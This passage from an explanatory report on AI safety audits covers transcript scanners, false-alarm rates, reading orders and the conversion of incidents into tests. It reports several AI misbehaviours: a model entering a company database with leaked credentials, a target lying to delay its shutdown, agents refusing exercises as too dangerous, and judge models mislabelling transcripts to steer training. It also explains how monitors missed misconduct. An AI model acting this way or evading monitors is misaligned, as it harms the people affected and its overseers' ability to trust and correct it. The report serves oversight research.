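The hacking incidents are stronger evidence for the objection. Anthropic's audits before release did not reveal that Mythos 5 could behave so badly because no test scenario had contained a hacking exercise with no permitted solution and mixed signs of whether it was real, not because the fault was well hidden. A success rate on planted faults therefore measures how well an audit finds faults that its scenarios can bring out, and is probably best treated as an upper limit on the success rate for other faults.

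Planted faults could also test a grouping method directly. A team could run the same seeds on several *AuditBench* models, mix the transcripts, and check whether the method puts each planted behaviour in its own group. All the models play PRISM-4, so their names wouldn't reveal which model produced a transcript. But a person would first have to mark which transcripts show the planted behaviour, because a model that invents citations may behave normally in a session where nobody asks for sources. The scores used for crashes, including the counts of split and merged bugs, would then work unchanged.

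### Checking an automatic reader

Automatic readers have to sort the transcripts before people see them, so a team needs to know how often those readers are wrong. The UK AI Security Institute has published a procedure for this, built around its tool Inspect Scout. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, illustrate it with a model that did unexpectedly badly on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises:

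1. Define the purpose. The team wanted to know whether it could trust the scores.
2. Put the transcripts in a database, remove incomplete runs, and record details such as the model and the score in a consistent form.
3. Read some of them. Several agents had declined steps as "too dangerous". A search for words such as "sorry" found a few refusals but missed many that used other language.
4. Make the question precise. The team now asked whether the agent had refused, either openly or by drifting into something else.
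5. Build a scanner, which is Inspect Scout's name for an automatic reader. Here a language model read each whole transcript and chose between no refusal, partial refusal, indirect refusal and complete refusal. An early version sometimes continued the hacking exercise instead of judging it, so the team made the instructions clearer.
6. Compare the scanner's answers with human labels.
7. Use the results, for instance to rerun the exercises that the agent had refused.

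For step 6, Dubois and colleagues recommend choosing transcripts from every category the scanner used, along with cases it was unsure about. If a scanner reports only what it finds, people must also read transcripts it did not flag, because that is the only way to find what it missed. Readers should get the transcripts in random order, without the scanner's answers. One careful person is enough for a factual question, such as whether a tool call failed. Several people should label each transcript for a question such as whether an answer was harmful, since they will often disagree.

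On 400 samples, the refusal scanner had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.998 for detecting whether there was a refusal. It chose the correct one of the four categories 99.0% of the time.

Several things limit how far these figures apply to an audit. Refusals are fairly obvious and were common in this test. The researcher who built the scanner also labelled the samples. After finding that some agents abandoned exercises by calling them unsolvable, the team widened the definition of indirect refusal and checked the scanner against the same labels again, so the second check was not independent. The paper also names GPT-5 as the scanner but credits the score to Sonnet 4, so it is unclear which model was measured. This matters because the team advises repeating the whole check whenever the model changes.

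Scanners can also filter out sessions that aren't worth reading. One ready-made example in UK AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* detects when an agent calls a tool it doesn't have, which usually indicates a fault in the test rather than the target.

### The length of the reading queue

A scanner with low error rates can still produce a long queue of false alarms if the behaviour is rare. Suppose an audit has 10,000 transcripts, 10 of which show serious misconduct. The judge catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the others:

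```
real cases flagged   = 10 × 0.90     = 9
false alarms         = 9,990 × 0.01  = about 100
total flags          = about 109
```

The judge classifies 99% of transcripts correctly, but only 8% of those it flags are real cases. At ten minutes per flag, a person needs 18 hours to find nine cases. Reducing the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would cut the queue to about 19 transcripts and the time to about three hours, which saves far more work than improving the catch rate.

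A second judge offers a choice between the two. If the second judge has the same error rates and the two make their mistakes independently, the results are:

| Rule | Real cases flagged (of 10) | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 9.0 | 100 |
| Both judges must flag | 8.1 | 1 |
| Either judge may flag | 9.9 | 199 |

Real judges do not err independently, because they read the same text. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's reasoning and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The model kept writing that it was in a simulation, which led the monitors to conclude that no real harm was happening. A second judge reading the same reasoning would probably make the same mistake.

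A mechanical filter that takes little compute can help if the behaviour leaves a definite trace. After the first incidents, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public addresses. That left 9.2 million, or about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. An earlier, narrower search of 141,000 transcripts had missed one of the four because an AI agent had left out some transcripts with internet access. A behaviour such as lying has no comparable trace to search for.

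#### What a random sample can show

Reading at random avoids the judge's mistakes, but it rarely finds anything rare. For a behaviour that occurs once in a thousand transcripts, the chance that 500 random transcripts include at least one case is

```
1 - 0.999^500 = 0.39
```

A reader would need about 3,000 transcripts to have a 95% chance of seeing it.

A random sample of the unflagged transcripts can, however, reveal a judge that misses many real cases. In the example, 9,891 transcripts have no flag, and one of them is a real case. If someone reads 500 of these and finds no real cases, the share of real cases among the unflagged transcripts is below 0.6% with 95% confidence. Since 0.6% of 9,891 is 59, the result is consistent with a judge that found 9 of 10 real cases and with one that found 9 of 68.

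Dubois and colleagues suggest running a broader scanner first when a behaviour is rare. To study agents that cheat by searching the web for answers, for example, a team can flag every transcript with internet use and have people label only those. Reviewers then find many more real cases per hour of reading, but they miss any cheating that the broad scanner does not flag.

### Which transcripts to read first

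A reviewer who can't finish the queue has to choose an order. For example, the ten invented transcripts from the previous section contain five false claims about work (A), two acts without permission (B), two reports to outsiders (C) and one lie that delayed the target's shutdown (D). Suppose the judge gives the reports to outsiders a 9, the unauthorised acts an 8, and the false claims and the lie a 5 or 6 each, and the reviewer has time for four transcripts.

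The table shows the chance of seeing each tendency. For the second row, grouping the transcripts by summaries of conduct produced three groups, and the fourth transcript comes from the largest. The third row applies the method that puts the most varied compiler failures first, on the assumption that transcripts from the same seed are more alike than transcripts from different seeds.

| Reading order | A | B | C | D |
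|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score first | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| One per group, then the largest group again | 100% | 100% | 100% | 33% |
| Least like those already read | 94% | 67% | 67% | 50% |
| Random | 98% | 67% | 67% | 40% |

If people read the highest-scoring transcripts first, all four places go to transcripts that show only two tendencies. They don't read any transcripts that show the most common problem or the most unusual one, because each of those contains only one false statement, which looks minor. In a real audit, people reading in this order also miss whatever the judge underrates, such as misconduct with a convincing excuse.

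Reading one transcript per group works best here, but only D was in the wrong group. With worse groups, the advantage disappears. If the team had grouped by seed, the result would be the same as in the third row. A large group can also hide a rare case, as with bug G in cxxfilt.

Choosing the transcript least like those already read gives the best chance of seeing D. But if the distance between transcripts is based on their whole text, the method mostly picks a transcript from each seed and does little better than chance. Comparing summaries that include the target's apparent aim would work better. The method would also put broken sessions near the top, since they differ from all the others, so the team should remove them first.

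Each reading order has a different weakness, so a mixture is safer than any one of them. Reviewers can reasonably spend most of their time on the highest-scoring transcripts, reading at most two per group, and divide the rest between unusual transcripts and a random sample of unflagged ones. The random sample is small because it is only there to check the judge.

Dubois and colleagues suggest also reading cases just above or below the judge's threshold, scenarios whose scores vary greatly between runs, and runs where the agent succeeded in suspiciously few steps, since it may have found a shortcut. They advise reading about five turns before and after a suspicious moment instead of the entire transcript.

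### Turning one transcript into a test

When a reader finds something odd, the next question is whether it will happen again. A fuzzer answers this for crashes by changing the input and looking for others that also crash. For a transcript, the developer changes the scenario. For transcript 10, in which the target falsely said that its notes had not finished copying, the work might go like this:

1. Run the same seed 20 more times and count the false statements.
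2. Remove one feature at a time. If the target still misreports the copying when nobody plans to switch it off, the lie has nothing to do with the shutdown.
3. Write new seeds that keep the necessary features and change the rest, such as a customer-service agent that must transfer its open cases before its replacement takes over.
4. Read the new transcripts to check that the auditing agent carried out the scenario properly, and correct the seeds.
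5. Define the outcomes exactly, have people label some transcripts, and check the judge against them.
6. Run the final version on other models and keep it for future audits.

Anthropic recommends trying draft seeds on older models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which misbehave more readily. If even those models behave well, the scenario probably gives a model no reason to misbehave.

The finished test is biased towards the models the developer used while writing it. Lynch and colleagues refined their scenarios against a few models and caution that others may score low only because nobody searched for a version that would elicit the behaviour from them.

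#### From the hacking incidents to standard tests

The system card for Claude Mythos Preview described the model searching for users' credentials through low-level access to running programs. This was a mild form of the recklessness Anthropic later saw in the Mythos 5 incident, where the model used a security company's leaked credentials to enter the company's database.

After the incidents, Anthropic built three kinds of scenario that are now standard in its pre-release testing. In one, the only solution to a hacking exercise lies outside the permitted systems. In another, the task is impossible unless the model breaks out of its restricted environment. The third uses the attack from an incident that involved OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. On the hacking exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer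 Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

The newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. The test therefore can't show whether they would avoid the central failure in the original transcript, which was not stopping in a real system. Anthropic treats the improvement with caution for this reason.

#### A judge that considered the consequences

Another test followed from errors that Lynch and colleagues noticed while reviewing audit transcripts. Claude Sonnet 4.6, acting as judge, had mislabelled transcripts in which the target stopped or delayed an experiment against its instructions. For the test, they chose 18 transcripts in which the target had refused, on ethical grounds, to help with mass surveillance or with experiments meant to distress AI models. The judge's only task was to label whether the target had followed its instructions,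 and the correct answer was always no.

The researchers kept the transcripts the same and changed what they told the judge about its labels. The table shows how often Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label.

| What the judge was told | Wrong labels |
|---|---|
| Developers will train future models away from transcripts labelled as disobedient | 85.6% |
| Developers will train future models away from transcripts labelled as obedient | 16.7% |
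| Nothing about consequences | 27.8% |

The first two rows differed only in the stated use of the label, so that must explain their different results. In some of their written reasoning, the judges acknowledge the refusal and then object to the training, which confirms this. With a stricter definition of obedience, Mythos Preview's error rate in the first condition fell to 6.7%, but the model gave no usable label 75.6% of the time, mostly because it declined to choose.

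Models from other companies made far fewer such errors. They might make more with other transcripts, because the ones tested all concerned refusals that Claude models are likely to approve of. As a precaution, an audit team can leave the purpose of the scores out of the judge's instructions and allow the judge to decline. It should also have people read some cases in which the judge may approve of the misconduct.

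### How much people read, and how far they agree with judges

Few audits report exactly how much people read. The clearest figure is Bowman's two hours on five models. If the 2,100 sessions were per model, as three runs of each seed would suggest, he had less than a second per transcript. He could have opened only a small selection, so his success depended on the judge ranking individual transcripts well.

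Lynch and colleagues found their cases by reading transcripts, then used GPT-5.5 for the counting. Their confidence intervals cover chance variation between runs but not GPT-5.5's labeling mistakes. But they published the transcripts, including all 240 from the sabotage scenario, so anyone can check the labels. In its study of the hacking incidents, Anthropic read outputs that its automatic graders had flagged but could not check every grader's output by hand. It trusts comparisons between conditions more than absolute rates, because a grader that is too strict or too lenient affects both sides of a comparison.

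Other researchers compare the judge's verdicts with people's on a sample of transcripts. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) evaluated 24 models on 904 scenarios and validated its AI scoring against human judges. This check is useful, but a high agreement rate is weak evidence that the judge can detect rare behaviour. In the audit with 10 bad transcripts among 10,000, a judge that called every transcript harmless would agree with a perfect human reader 99.9% of the time. Measures that correct for chance agreement, such as Krippendorff's alpha, would score that judge at about 0.

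The useful measure of a judge is the share of bad transcripts it catches, and estimating that share takes many bad transcripts. If people have labelled only 10 and the judge catches 9, the 95% confidence interval for its catch rate is 60% to 98%. If it catches 180 of 200, the interval is 85% to 93%. An ordinary audit of a well-behaved model may never produce 200 bad transcripts, but models with planted behaviours can produce them in an afternoon. People would still need to label them, and the catch rate would apply only to the kinds of misconduct that someone had thought to plant.
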